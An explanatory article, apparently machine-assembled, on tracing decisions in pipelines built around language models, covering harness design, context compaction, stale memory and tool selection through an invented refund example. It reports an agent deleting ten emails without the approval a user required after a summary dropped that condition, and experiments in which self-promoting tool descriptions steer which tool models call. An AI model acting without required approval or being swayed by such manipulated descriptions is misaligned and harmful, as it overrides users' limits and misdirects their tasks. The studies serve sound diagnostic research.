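# Decisions made by language models inside larger AI systems, and how far they can be traced to design choices

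## What a pipeline with language-model components is, and what counts as a decision

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Drawing from those probabilities produces more text. This is the model's only output, so it cannot look up an order, send a payment or fetch last week's conversation. Products that do these things combine the model with ordinary software, and many call several models or call the same model many times. When such a product does something unwanted, the cause might be a line of code, a sentence in the instructions, a setting, or something the model learned in training.

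The practice of studying the whole system, and not just the model, owes much to *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, a post by Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) on the blog of Berkeley's AI research group. The post defined a compound AI system as one with "multiple interacting components, including multiple calls to models, retrievers, or external tools". (A retriever is a search component that fetches documents for the model's input.) One of its examples was AlphaCode 2, Google's system for programming contests, which generated up to a million candidate solutions to a problem and then filtered them. Another was ChatGPT Plus, in which the model itself decided when to call a web browser or a code interpreter. These examples raise a design question that the post left open, which is whether the control logic should sit in code that calls a model or be driven by a model.

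*AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines a step as outside a model if the model's training did not produce it. A model combined with a program that rewrites a user's question before passing it on is therefore a compound system. Some models contain a gate that routes each input to specialised subnetworks. If the gate and subnetworks were trained together in one run, they form a single model. If a separate gate picks among separately trained models, the result is a system, though a user might notice no difference. The distinction matters for tracing because somebody usually wrote down the steps outside a model, unless another model performs them, but nobody wrote down the steps inside it.

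A pipeline is a system that combines one or more language models with code, tools, data stores and sometimes people. Its components are its separable parts, such as model calls, prompts, tools, memory stores and control code.

In an invented example, an online shop runs a refund pipeline in which a language model has three tools. A tool is a function in ordinary code that the model can request by writing its name and arguments. `lookup_order` returns an order's price, date and delivery status, `issue_refund` sends money, and `escalate` hands the case to an employee. A customer writes that a coffee machine worth 180 euros never arrived, although the carrier delivered it two days earlier. The pipeline refunds the 180 euros without calling `lookup_order`.

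The harness is everything around the shop's model that turns its output into action: the prompts, the tool definitions, the control loop, the memory and the permissions. In the programming product Claude Code, for example, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness around it, according to the product documentation cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026). *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, dates the term "harness engineering" to February 2026 and credits an engineering series from the software company LangChain with popularising the equation "Agent = Model + Harness".

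The word "harness" still has "no settled definition", according to Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*. They divide the harness by function into eight components: planning, context and memory, tool interfaces, standing instructions, the sandbox that limits what code can reach, permissions, checks and records, and the runtime that handles retries and timeouts. They exclude the model's weights, its training data and the environment it acts on. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use "harness" only for the software that runs the loop and call the added tools and memory modules a "scaffold". Gertler and colleagues reject that split because systems keep reassembling the scaffold while they run. The wider sense is more useful for tracing.

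Even a fairly modest change to the harness around a model can alter what the system does. Gertler and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 app-development tasks (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another, though these counts are small and the computing budgets were not matched. A stronger comparison used the same model on 169 real software bugs and changed only a package of harness features, and complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. An investigator therefore cannot tell from an outcome alone whether to look at the model or at its surroundings.

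Systems also differ in whether the order of steps is fixed in advance. In a December 2024 post for Anthropic, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang define a workflow as a system that runs models and tools along predefined code paths, and an agent as one in which the model directs its own process and tool use. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, praises them for stating their definition and complains that most people who use the word "agent" assume everyone means the same thing by it. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents by a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and repeats.

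The refund pipeline could take either form. If it were a workflow, its code would call `lookup_order` for every complaint and then ask the model only whether to refund or escalate. If it were an agent, the model would choose the next tool at each step. The invented incident suggests an agent, because that workflow could not have skipped the lookup. Many systems mix the two, with an agent inside one stage of a workflow, and how much freedom deployed systems give the model has to be measured.

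### One step as a formula

Each turn of such a system has the same three parts. The harness assembles a context, which is the full text the model receives before its next output. The model produces an action. Code carries the action out and adds the result to the history. In symbols, for step $t$:

$$c_t = B(h_t, d) \qquad a_t \sim p_\theta(a \mid c_t) \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t + (a_t, o_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far, $d$ is the set of design choices in the harness, and $B$ is the procedure that builds the context $c_t$ from both. The model's weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusted, determine the probability $p_\theta(a \mid c_t)$ of each possible action $a$ given that context. The sign $\sim$ means that the system draws one action from those probabilities, and $o_t$ is what came back when code executed the action, such as an order record or an error message.

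Recent papers use closely related notation. Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, write a model call as $y = LM_m(c)$, a function from context to output. The sampling version of the notation here allows for chance, since the same context can lead to different actions on different runs. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes an agent by its model, instructions, tools and orchestration code, and a run as a list of pairs $(a_1, o_1), (a_2, o_2), \ldots$, the same pairs that accumulate in $h$.

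An action is itself a piece of text, and the model generates it one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. If the tokens are $a^1, \dots, a^n$, then

$$p_\theta(a \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(a^i \mid c, a^1, \dots, a^{i-1}).$$

The choice between two tools can therefore depend on a single token, the first one where their names differ. Suppose that in the shop's case the model assigned probabilities of 0.7 to `issue_refund`, 0.2 to `lookup_order` and 0.1 to `escalate`. Sampling selected `issue_refund`. Code read the amount from the generated text, sent the money, and added a success message to the history. At the next step the context included that message, and the model wrote the customer a friendly confirmation.

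A decision is a point at which the system could have done more than one thing and a component's output determined which. Calling it a decision does not imply that the component deliberated. A decision belongs to the model if, with the context unchanged, a different model output would have made the system do something else. In the refund example, if the model had called `lookup_order` instead of `issue_refund`, no money would have moved at that step, so the decision was the model's. This would be true even if `issue_refund` had a probability of 0.999, because the test is what the code would have done with another output, however unlikely.

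If the code does the same thing whatever the model writes, the decision belongs to the code. Examples are a lookup that runs before every model call and a rule that blocks all refunds above 500 euros. A decision can also be shared between the model and the code. For example, the model might write "a refund seems fair, but escalate if the parcel shows as delivered", and a parser that searches for the word "refund" then issues the refund. A different output or a different parser would have changed the result.

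The probability $p_\theta(a \mid c)$ depends on the weights and the context, and the context depends on the design choices in the harness and on everything that happened earlier in the run. So even when the model makes a decision, the cause can be a sentence that an employee wrote six months earlier.

### Where a design choice can sit

A design choice is something that a person or team set and could have set differently. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists what people adjust in a harness: prompts, tools and their descriptions, infrastructure, the logic that orders the steps, automatic checks, and model settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. For tracing, these items can be grouped into code, text and configuration. The model's weights are a fourth category, outside the harness. Any of the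 four could account for the unchecked refund.

| Place | What people set there | A possible cause of the 180-euro refund |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Control loop, parsers, checks, the inner workings of tools | No condition blocks `issue_refund` when `lookup_order` has not yet run |
| Text | System prompt, examples, tool schemas (the name, description and argument format of each tool) | The description of `issue_refund` reads "use when a parcel is missing" and omits delivery status |
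| Configuration | Model version, temperature, permission rules, thresholds | Refunds need an employee's approval only from 200 euros upwards |
| Weights | Training data and training objective | Training rewarded short conversations with satisfied customers, and the model acquired a tendency to pay first |

The places differ in how firmly a choice binds the system. A check or threshold enforced in code holds for every output the model could give, while an instruction in text only changes how likely each output is. Gertler and colleagues make the same point about standing instructions, which the model receives as context. They say that a check that must always happen needs a control outside the model's discretion. If the shop's prompt had said "always check delivery first", the probability of an immediate refund would presumably have fallen, but not necessarily to zero.

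Designers can move a choice from one part of a pipeline to another. Pan and colleagues took harnesses whose policy was written in program code and rewrote the policy as short documents in plain English. A general-purpose runtime then had a model carry out the documents, while exact operations such as running tests stayed in code. For one coding harness, about 60,000 tokens of code and related material became a document of 2,900 tokens. With the same model, the rewritten version resolved 73% of the software bugs in the test, against 67% for the original. The runtime changed along with the policy, so the gain is only weak evidence that writing the policy in English helps. On desktop tasks the success rates were nearly equal, but the rewritten version sometimes used shell commands or file edits for jobs that the harness described as work in a graphical interface. The policy had become far easier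 to read, and the model now decided details that would have been fixed in a stricter program.

Code, text and configuration contain a design choice more or less as somebody made it, but no line in the weights reads "pay first". A developer chose some data and an objective, an optimisation procedure adjusted billions of numbers, and the tendency resulted, perhaps without anyone wanting it. The boundary between weights and harness is also not always clear. Gertler and colleagues note that developers train models together with particular harnesses, so a learned habit may suit one set of tools and work badly with the next. They also describe agents that edit their own tools and settings during a run. A model may then have written a line of configuration, and the human design choice is the earlier decision to allow the edit.

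More than one row of the table can be true at once. If the shop adds the missing condition to its code, no refund will go out unchecked again, regardless of the prompt or what the model learned. That repair doesn't explain why the model produced `issue_refund` instead of `lookup_order`, and the same tendency could appear at another point where nobody has written a check. Finding something that would have prevented an outcome is easier than finding out why a component produced a particular output.

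### Two positions on traceability

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes traceability as the ability to link an outcome to design choices, data use and the people responsible. In one of its scenarios, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank needs to know which model version was live, which prompt templates and sampling settings were active, and how the rollout switches were set. Such records cover text and configuration well, and version control can do the same for code. For the weights, the records contain only a version number, which identifies them without explaining anything about them.

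Researchers disagree about whether that gap is serious. Some argue that splitting a system into parts makes its decisions traceable. Van Clief and McDermott (2026) make the boldest version of this claim in *Interpretable Context Methodology*. They build pipelines out of numbered folders, in which each stage reads and writes text files that a person can open and edit before the next stage runs. They call such a pipeline "inherently interpretable" and say there is nothing to explain because nothing was hidden. Barrak (2025) makes a more guarded engineering case in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, using a chain of planner, executor and critic. He argues that clear roles, structured handoffs and saved records let an investigator see which component did what at each step. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue along similar lines in *Language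 Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They stress that agents built around language models store their goals in human-readable sentences, and that their behaviour can be predicted from their beliefs and desires.

The opposing position is that a learned component stays opaque whatever system is built around it. The closest statement of this position is in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026), by Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, most of them at the Vector Institute in Canada. They write that agents' internal reasoning, including how agents break down and rank goals, remains "largely unobservable", which makes it hard to trace how an agent reached a conclusion. They also call for new interpretation methods built for such systems, so their claim is about current practice. They do not defend the stronger claim that no arrangement of components could ever help.

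Splitting a system up may also create problems. Ojewale and colleagues warn that modularity "can obscure responsibility rather than clarify it", because failures appear where organisations and subsystems meet. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write that systems with several model roles can carry one model's error through several roles and hide which component made the choice that mattered. Van Clief and McDermott's claim also covers less than its wording suggests. Their method suits sequential work in which a person reviews every stage and handles the branching, so the pipeline leaves few of the awkward decisions to a model.

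In terms of the formula, the first position is most convincing about $c$ and $a$, which are texts that anyone can save and read. The second concerns $p_\theta$, the step from $c$ to $a$. The shop's files could show what the model received and produced, but not why 0.7 of the probability went to `issue_refund`. The shop can also experiment by changing the text. If rewriting one sentence in a tool description lowers that probability to 0.05, the shop has traced the decision to a piece of text, at least in the sense that matters for fixing it, without examining the model's internals. If no rewording makes a difference but swapping in another model does, the decision traces to the weights. Tracing it further requires studying the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a context) or the record of how its developer trained it.

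## How a model reads the state of the system around it

The shop's model has the same weights for every customer, so anything specific to this coffee machine has to reach the model as text. The carrier's database may list the parcel as delivered, but this affects the model's output only if the harness puts it into the context $c_t$. Let $s_t$ be the true state of the system at step $t$, including the contents of the databases, the position of the parcel and the money already paid. The probability of the model choosing action $a$, $p_\theta(a \mid c_t)$, depends on $s_t$ only through $c_t$. If the harness builds the same context for a delivered parcel as for a lost one, each action has the same probability in both cases.

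How well the model reads the system's state therefore depends a good deal on $B$, the procedure that builds the context. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of harness design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) write that the fact the model needs may be missing, buried in noise, out of date, or at a level of detail that doesn't help with the next decision. They argue that many failures on long tasks are partly due to these problems and not to reasoning alone.

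### Selecting and encoding

Someone has to choose which sources the harness consults and which parts of each result it passes to the model. The shop's order record might have sixty fields, of which `lookup_order` returns eight. If a developer wrote the tool for the accounts department and left out the delivery status, the model will lack that fact on every run, and rewording the prompt can't supply it. Returning all sixty fields isn't obviously better, because long results cost more and contain more distractions. Someone also has to choose when the harness fetches the data. If it fetches the order only once, at the start of a conversation, it may still show "in transit" after the carrier has delivered the parcel.

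Code then turns the result into text, and small formatting decisions can cause misreadings. Suppose the carrier uses the status code `DLV_2` and the harness passes it on unchanged. The model could read this as "delivered" or "second delivery attempt". Similarly, an empty field could mean that the parcel hasn't arrived or that the carrier's server didn't respond. Guo and colleagues cite the coding agent SWE-agent as evidence that such decisions matter. Its developers redesigned the commands and feedback through which a model works on code, and the same model performed substantially better.

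### Cutting and summarising

Every turn adds to the history, but a model accepts only a limited length of input, called its context window. When the history no longer fits, the harness must build a shorter version, a process called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever the harness discards no longer reaches the model in later steps of the session. Developers also have reasons to compact before the window is full. *Slipstream* (2026) cites studies in which accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85% as the context grew, even though the context still contained all the relevant information.

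The simplest way to compact a model's context is to delete part of it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests a pruning rule that keeps the latest exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool results. The rule replaces older results with a placeholder but keeps the name and arguments of each call. The model can then tell, for example, that the system looked up an order, but not what the lookup returned. This loss of information can be traced to the token limit set in the configuration. The placeholder shows the model where information is missing.

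Summarising usually leaves no visible gap. The harness prompts a model to write up the work so far, often when the context reaches 90 to 95% of the window, and then starts a fresh context from that text. Developers choose the trigger, the instructions for the summary, the model that writes it and the material that stays word for word. On a long run this happens repeatedly:

$$m_{k+1} = C(m_k, h_k)$$

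Here $m_k$ is the $k$-th summary, $h_k$ is the history since that summary, and $C$ is the summarising step. If a fact is missing from $m_k$ and is not restated in $h_k$, it can reappear in $m_{k+1}$ only as a guess.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much compressing an agent's history harms its performance. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three runs out of three: 79 web searches, 96 software repairs and 25 office jobs. They stopped each run after a quarter, a half or three quarters of its steps and had a model compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with the files as the run had left them and no more actions than the successful run had needed from that point. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve summarising models, and 68.5% with the best one, Claude Opus 5. The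 fall from 100% probably overstates the harm somewhat, because an agent with its full history would also sometimes fail to finish within such a tight limit.

Among the failed runs, repetition of finished work was 18 percentage points higher when a summary left out something critical. Other summaries presented a tentative finding as settled, and this error was more common in runs that failed early than in runs that used up their actions. These are correlations, but they are consistent with summaries misleading by omission and by overstating certainty.

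The damage also depended on where the state was stored. For web searches, where the evidence was mostly in the conversation, accuracy fell from 52.9% to 34.6% as the cut came later in the run. For software repairs, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, since by then much of the repair was already in the files. Chen and colleagues checked this explanation by removing both the history and the summary at the three-quarter point. The agent still solved 71.9% of the repairs from the half-finished code, compared with 15.6% from the untouched code.

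This helps to explain why Salle and colleagues found much less harm. They ran agents on very long jobs, such as replicating a machine-learning paper or rebuilding a program, and forced summaries at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The threshold didn't measurably affect the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. At the lowest threshold, the paper-replication score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38. These agents could re-read their progress from disk and didn't face the tight action limit that Chen and colleagues imposed.

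The summaries also lost some of the user's rules, which the scores did not reflect. In the program-rebuilding task, the first message contained three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. The first summary dropped about one of the three on average, and by the tenth about two were gone, even though the instructions for the summary explicitly included keeping the user's constraints. In 44 real coding sessions with users, summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can look at a finished file to see what it was building, but usually can't tell from the file what the user had forbidden.

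*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a case in which a summary omitted a user's condition that the agent get approval first, and recast the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user prompted it to continue, the agent deleted ten emails without approval. In the same study, at most 28.6% of naturally occurring constraints from coding work survived summarising, far below the roughly 64% implied by Salle and colleagues' figures for comparable instructions. The sessions and summarising setups differ, so it is hard to say which rate is more typical.

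Summarising can sometimes help, however. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) reports that compaction raised the share of software bugs solved in long sessions by 12.3 percentage points for a fairly small model. The statistical evidence is thin ($p = 0.043$), and the gain vanished under a tight time limit.

### Retrieving memories

A memory store keeps text from earlier sessions outside the context, and a search step retrieves the parts that look relevant. Developers choose what the system saves, how it ranks entries, how many it retrieves and whether a new entry replaces an old one. Ranking by similarity of meaning is risky because an outdated entry can match a question as well as a current one.

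*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 invented scenarios. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg, without connecting the two. The researchers asked three types of question. The table shows the share that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ordinary models tested, answered correctly with the whole history in its context. The columns separate cases where the new fact concerns the same matter as the old one from cases where it changes the old one indirectly, as the broken leg does.

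| Type of question | Example | Same matter | Indirect change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| With an outdated premise | Since the user cycles every day, what maintenance does the bike need? | 30% | 14% |
| Ordinary request | Suggest a commute for this week | 71% | 55% |

The model could often identify the outdated fact when asked about it, but it usually accepted questions that assumed the fact was still true. A complaint to a shop, such as "My coffee machine never arrived, please refund me", similarly contains a premise that the pipeline ought to check.

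Adding a memory system didn't reliably help. LightMem, the strongest existing one in the test, retrieved the newer evidence for 77.5% of the direct and premise questions, but it ranked the old evidence first in more than 84% of them. Even when it retrieved the newer evidence, it failed 99% of the premise questions. It ran on GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by 2026 standards, so the exact rate is weak evidence about current products. But the result does show that an investigator can't conclude that the right fact influenced the answer just because it was in the context.

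### State that the harness writes down

An alternative is to keep an explicit record of the current state, such as a plan with finished steps ticked off or a status file, and show it to the model at every turn. The system then works out the latest values and what else changed as a result once, when it writes the entry, so the model doesn't have to infer them from the history at each step. A person can also read the record. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a conversation, a memory of past episodes and a resumable task record as interchangeable.

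*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) gives an example of such a record. Its prompt contains a block with the current state, including task progress, and instructs the model to add newly observed facts, correct values that stronger evidence contradicts, and remove only what has proved stale. Predictions stay separate from observed facts. The model must also give a short summary of the evidence for each update, which an investigator can use to trace the change.

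In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a record helps. They call it "state drift" when the relevant fact is in the context but the model acts on a stale or incomplete version of the state. Their benchmark has 322 questions about conversations in which people revise figures, rules and decisions. The longest conversations are about 15,000 tokens, so nothing has to be cut. With the full conversation in its context, the best model answered 27.7% of the questions correctly, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 36.3% when a separate program tracked which values had replaced which and flagged anything that depended on a changed value.

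Those low scores came from small or cheap models with their reasoning mode switched off, on questions the researchers had built so that shortcuts, such as trusting the most frequently repeated value, would fail. On a more ordinary memory test with all the evidence in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed only 36 of 306 questions, and model judges attributed 16 of the misses to drift. The evidence that structure helps is stronger. On a sample of 60 questions, prompting the model to write out each value's history before answering raised accuracy by 32 to 67 points across six memory and search systems. A control prompt with the same word limit and cost accounted for part of the gain, leaving 15 to 32 points for the structure itself.

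Chao and colleagues report a still larger gain from a prototype that decides, whenever new information arrives, whether each related memory is still active or stale. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score on their own benchmark from 8.7% to 68.0%. The improvement was greatest on questions with an outdated premise. On ordinary requests, the prototype scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without it.

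An explicit record can also introduce errors. In both of these designs, a language model helps decide what is outdated, and any wrong entry then reaches the acting model at every later turn, looking like an established fact. The tests also don't fully match the shop's problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that STALE tests whether an agent knows that a value is stale, not whether it avoids making a tool call based on it.

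### When the user changes the state too

In the examples so far, the system could mostly look things up itself. In technical support, part of the state is on the customer's device. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation. A support agent for a phone company can query and change the customer database, while a simulated customer, played by another language model, can inspect and change the settings of a simulated phone. The agent can't see the phone directly, so it has to ask whether airplane mode is on, and its knowledge goes out of date if the customer then changes a setting without mentioning it. A program checks the final state to see whether the problem is solved.

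On single attempts at the 114 phone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 34% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. Both models date from early 2025, so these scores don't show how well current models would do. The more informative result is that success rose by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini when the researchers gave the agent the customer's tools and a written description of the problem. The models could solve many of the cases they had otherwise failed when they could read and change the phone themselves. Reading state doesn't explain the whole difference, though. In the ordinary setting, the agent also has to get a simulated customer to carry out instructions, and in three of 50 sampled conversations the customer made an error that prevented success.

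### A refund that makes sense in its context

The unchecked refund could have begun with a summary. Suppose the carrier delivers the coffee machine on Monday. On Tuesday the customer asks the shop to correct a billing address. The pipeline calls `lookup_order`, and the result includes the price, the shipping date and the status "delivered". At the end of the session the harness has a model summarise the conversation, with an instruction to keep what is needed for the customer's request. The summary reads: "Order details retrieved. Coffee machine, 180 euros, shipped last week. Billing address corrected." On Wednesday the customer writes that the machine never arrived.

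The model's context now contains an expensive order, a shipping date and a complaint, but no sign of a delivery. It also contains a note that the system already retrieved the order details, which makes another call to `lookup_order` look redundant. The model infers that the parcel was lost and issues the refund.

Some invented numbers show how reasonable this inference is. Of 1,000 parcels, let 20 get lost and 980 arrive. All 20 customers without a parcel complain, and so do 10 of the others, perhaps because a neighbour took the parcel in. The carrier's records show "delivered" for every parcel that arrived and, by mistake, for one that didn't. Then

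$$P(\text{lost} \mid \text{complaint}) = \frac{20}{20 + 10} \approx 0.67$$

$$P(\text{lost} \mid \text{complaint, status "delivered"}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10} \approx 0.09.$$

Judging by the summary alone, the customer is probably right, and a careful employee might well have made the same decision as the model. But the summary omits the delivery field, which gives the shop reason to look into the matter before paying. The refund step looks normal when read alone, but someone who compares it with the order database may wrongly conclude that the model ignored the delivery status.

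The model's own tendencies still play a part, since a more cautious model might have noticed that the delivery status was missing and looked it up. But the error entered the system on Tuesday, when the summary dropped the field. The instruction for the summary is an obvious possible cause, because the delivery status had no bearing on a billing address. If a better instruction keeps the field in place, the shop has traced the refund to a sentence in a prompt. But a better instruction may not be enough. In Salle and colleagues' experiment, models were given the same instruction to preserve constraints, yet Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 of the three rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. In a case like that, the error traces back to another model's output, and to what that model learned about which details a summary can leave out.

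## How a model decides whether to call a tool, and which one

Even when the context contains every relevant fact, the model still has to choose the next step. In the refund pipeline that step is a tool call, and the model chooses it with rather little information about the tools.

### One call, step by step

The harness first puts the tool schemas into the context. The shop's schema for refunds might look like this:

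```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refunds an order. Use when a parcel is missing.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

During training, the model learned to request tools in a fixed format, typically a marker that opens the call, followed by the tool's name and arguments. When the harness finds the marker in the output, it separates the name from the arguments and checks both. For a refund, it checks that the tool `issue_refund` exists and that `amount` is a number, and it may also apply permission rules. If the call passes, code pays the refund, and the result goes into the model's next context. If a check fails, the harness can return an error message so that the model can retry.

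These checks mostly concern form, so a refund of 1,800 euros passes as easily as one of 180 unless someone has written a rule against the larger amount.

In the common tool-calling interfaces, the only information a model gets about a tool is its schema (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*). One version of `issue_refund` might check the delivery status before paying and another might not, but the model couldn't distinguish them using the schema above.

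Because the model writes a call from left to right, the probability of the call splits into three factors:

$$p(\text{action} \mid c) = p(\text{call} \mid c) \cdot p(\text{tool} \mid c, \text{call}) \cdot p(\text{arguments} \mid c, \text{call}, \text{tool})$$

In the shop's case, the probabilities of calling each of the three tools added up to 1, so the model was certain to call one of them, and it chose `issue_refund` with probability 0.7. If it then had a 0.95 chance of writing the right order number and amount, the probability of that exact refund was $1 \times 0.7 \times 0.95 \approx 0.67$.

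### Tools from other people's servers

Developers can write tool schemas themselves, but many pipelines get them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced this standard in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A payment company, for example, might run an MCP server that offers refund tools. Client software in the shop's harness requests the tool definitions from the server and passes them to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the name and arguments, and the server runs the code and returns the result.

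Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, a server can also announce that its tools have changed, and the client then fetches the list again. The text in the model's context can therefore change even if nobody at the shop has made a change. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification also allows the list to vary with the caller's authorisation.

The official documentation of the Model Context Protocol describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them on its own. It recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but the protocol leaves the user interface to application developers.

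### Whether to call a tool at all

*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) distinguishes four options at this point: call a tool, ask the user for missing information, answer directly, or decline. The shop's model might choose wrongly by calling `issue_refund` before it has an order number, telling the customer that the parcel is lost without looking anything up, or refusing a request that it could easily have handled.

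On a test split of 548 questions, Qwen3-8B called a tool 87 times when it should have declined, and the smaller Qwen3-4B did so 124 times. Both models are small, so these counts don't apply to the strongest current models. Li and Li changed some of these decisions by altering the models' activations, but one alteration also made many correct decisions wrong.

A model can also call a tool and then disregard the result. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) examined cases where a tool and the model's learned knowledge disagree. Llama-3.3 70B favoured the tool in 44.3% of outputs and its learned knowledge in 40.2%, while QwQ, a reasoning model, favoured the tool in 0.1%. So, as with retrieved memories, a `lookup_order` call doesn't prove that its result affected the refund.

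### Which tool: the effect of wording

Faghih and colleagues tested how much a tool's description alone can affect whether a model chooses it. They took 258 questions from a standard function-calling benchmark, each with one suitable tool, and added a second copy of the tool with an edited description. They ran every pair in both orders. The table shows how often each copy received a correct call. A model could call both copies, so the percentages for a pair can add up to more than 100%.

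| Added to the description | GPT-4.1, edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B, edited / original |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective function, to call whenever possible | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| Claim of active maintenance | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| "Developed by Google" | 66.7% / 46.5% | 37.4% / 37.6% |
| A usage example | 47.3% / 41.9% | 46.7% / 29.3% |
| Six edits together | 75.6% / 6.2% | 69.6% / 6.2% |

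Of the single edits, only the usage example shows the model how to use the tool. The others are closer to advertising, and nothing in the experiment made their claims true. The models still got about as many questions right overall, so an accuracy score would not have revealed the shift.

Faghih and colleagues extended the test to ten models, and the claim of effectiveness worked on all of them. It worked best on o4-mini, which is trained to reason before it answers, so longer reasoning is not an obvious fix.

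In this experiment somebody had edited one description to win. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, looked for preferences among real tools that nobody had edited for the purpose. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable services, such as five weather forecasts, and wrote 100 requests per group that all five could satisfy. Each request ran five times, with the list rotated so that every service came first once. If $P_i$ is the share of calls that service $i$ receives and $K$ is the number of services, the bias is

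$$\delta = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left| P_i - \frac{1}{K} \right|.$$

With five services, the bias score is 0 if calls are spread evenly and 0.8 if one service gets every call. Across seven models, the score for bias towards particular services ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. The score for bias towards particular positions in the list, calculated with the same formula, ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. Position affected the models' choices more when no service stood out. Several models from different companies favoured the same services.

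Blankenstein and colleagues then measured seven features to look for the causes. Similarity between the request and the tool's description predicted selection best, but a linear model using all seven features explained less than 40% of the variation in selection. Scrambling the descriptions changed the choices more than scrambling the names did. When the researchers scrambled nearly all the meaningful text, the choices became more lopsided, so part of the preference doesn't depend on anything a person could read in the schema.

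Some of that remainder could come from training. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens full of material about one language-identification service. The service's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training, and then only to 12.8%, still below an even share of 20%. Exposure can therefore create a preference, but the experiment doesn't show that it produced the preferences found in the commercial models.

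*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) provides other evidence of learned habits. It describes a test in which six open models received each request ten times, without the list of available tools. Each model still tended to name the same tool for a given request. On average, the most frequent choice made up 61% to 78% of a model's answers, depending on the model.

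### Argument names and list position

The most recent of these experiments points to a part of the schema that people write mainly for the parser. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, collected 169 MCP tools called `send_email` and found 78 different sets of parameters among them. They then offered five 2026 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, sets of tools that differed in a single field, and fitted the choices to this formula:

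$$\Pr(\text{tool } i) = \frac{\exp(\beta x_i + \gamma_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta x_j + \gamma_j)}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if tool $i$ has the more common or more complete version of the field and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is the effect of that version, and $\gamma_i$ is the effect of the tool's place in the list. Among the statistically clear effects, the median size was 3.82 for parameters, which multiplies the odds of selection by about 46. It was 1.48 for server names, a factor of about 4.4, and tool names rarely mattered.

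The effect of renaming a parameter depends on the new name. In a choice between two tools, renaming one tool's `to` parameter to `recipient_id` cut that tool's share of selections to between 1% and 10%, while renaming it to `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` signals an internal identifier, which the user's request didn't contain. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same written explanation of the field, which is consistent with that interpretation.

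This seems to conflict with *BiasBusters*, where changing only the parameters had the least effect. But *BiasBusters* scrambled the parameters' descriptions and left other parts of the schema intact, while Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and structure. The two experiments also used different models.

When tools differed little, the models often chose by list position. Given two order-placing tools that differed only in server or tool name, all five models picked the one listed first in 92% to 100% of trials. A difference in function could outweigh position. When the user asked to copy someone in on an email and only one tool had a `cc` field, every model chose that tool, even when it was listed second.

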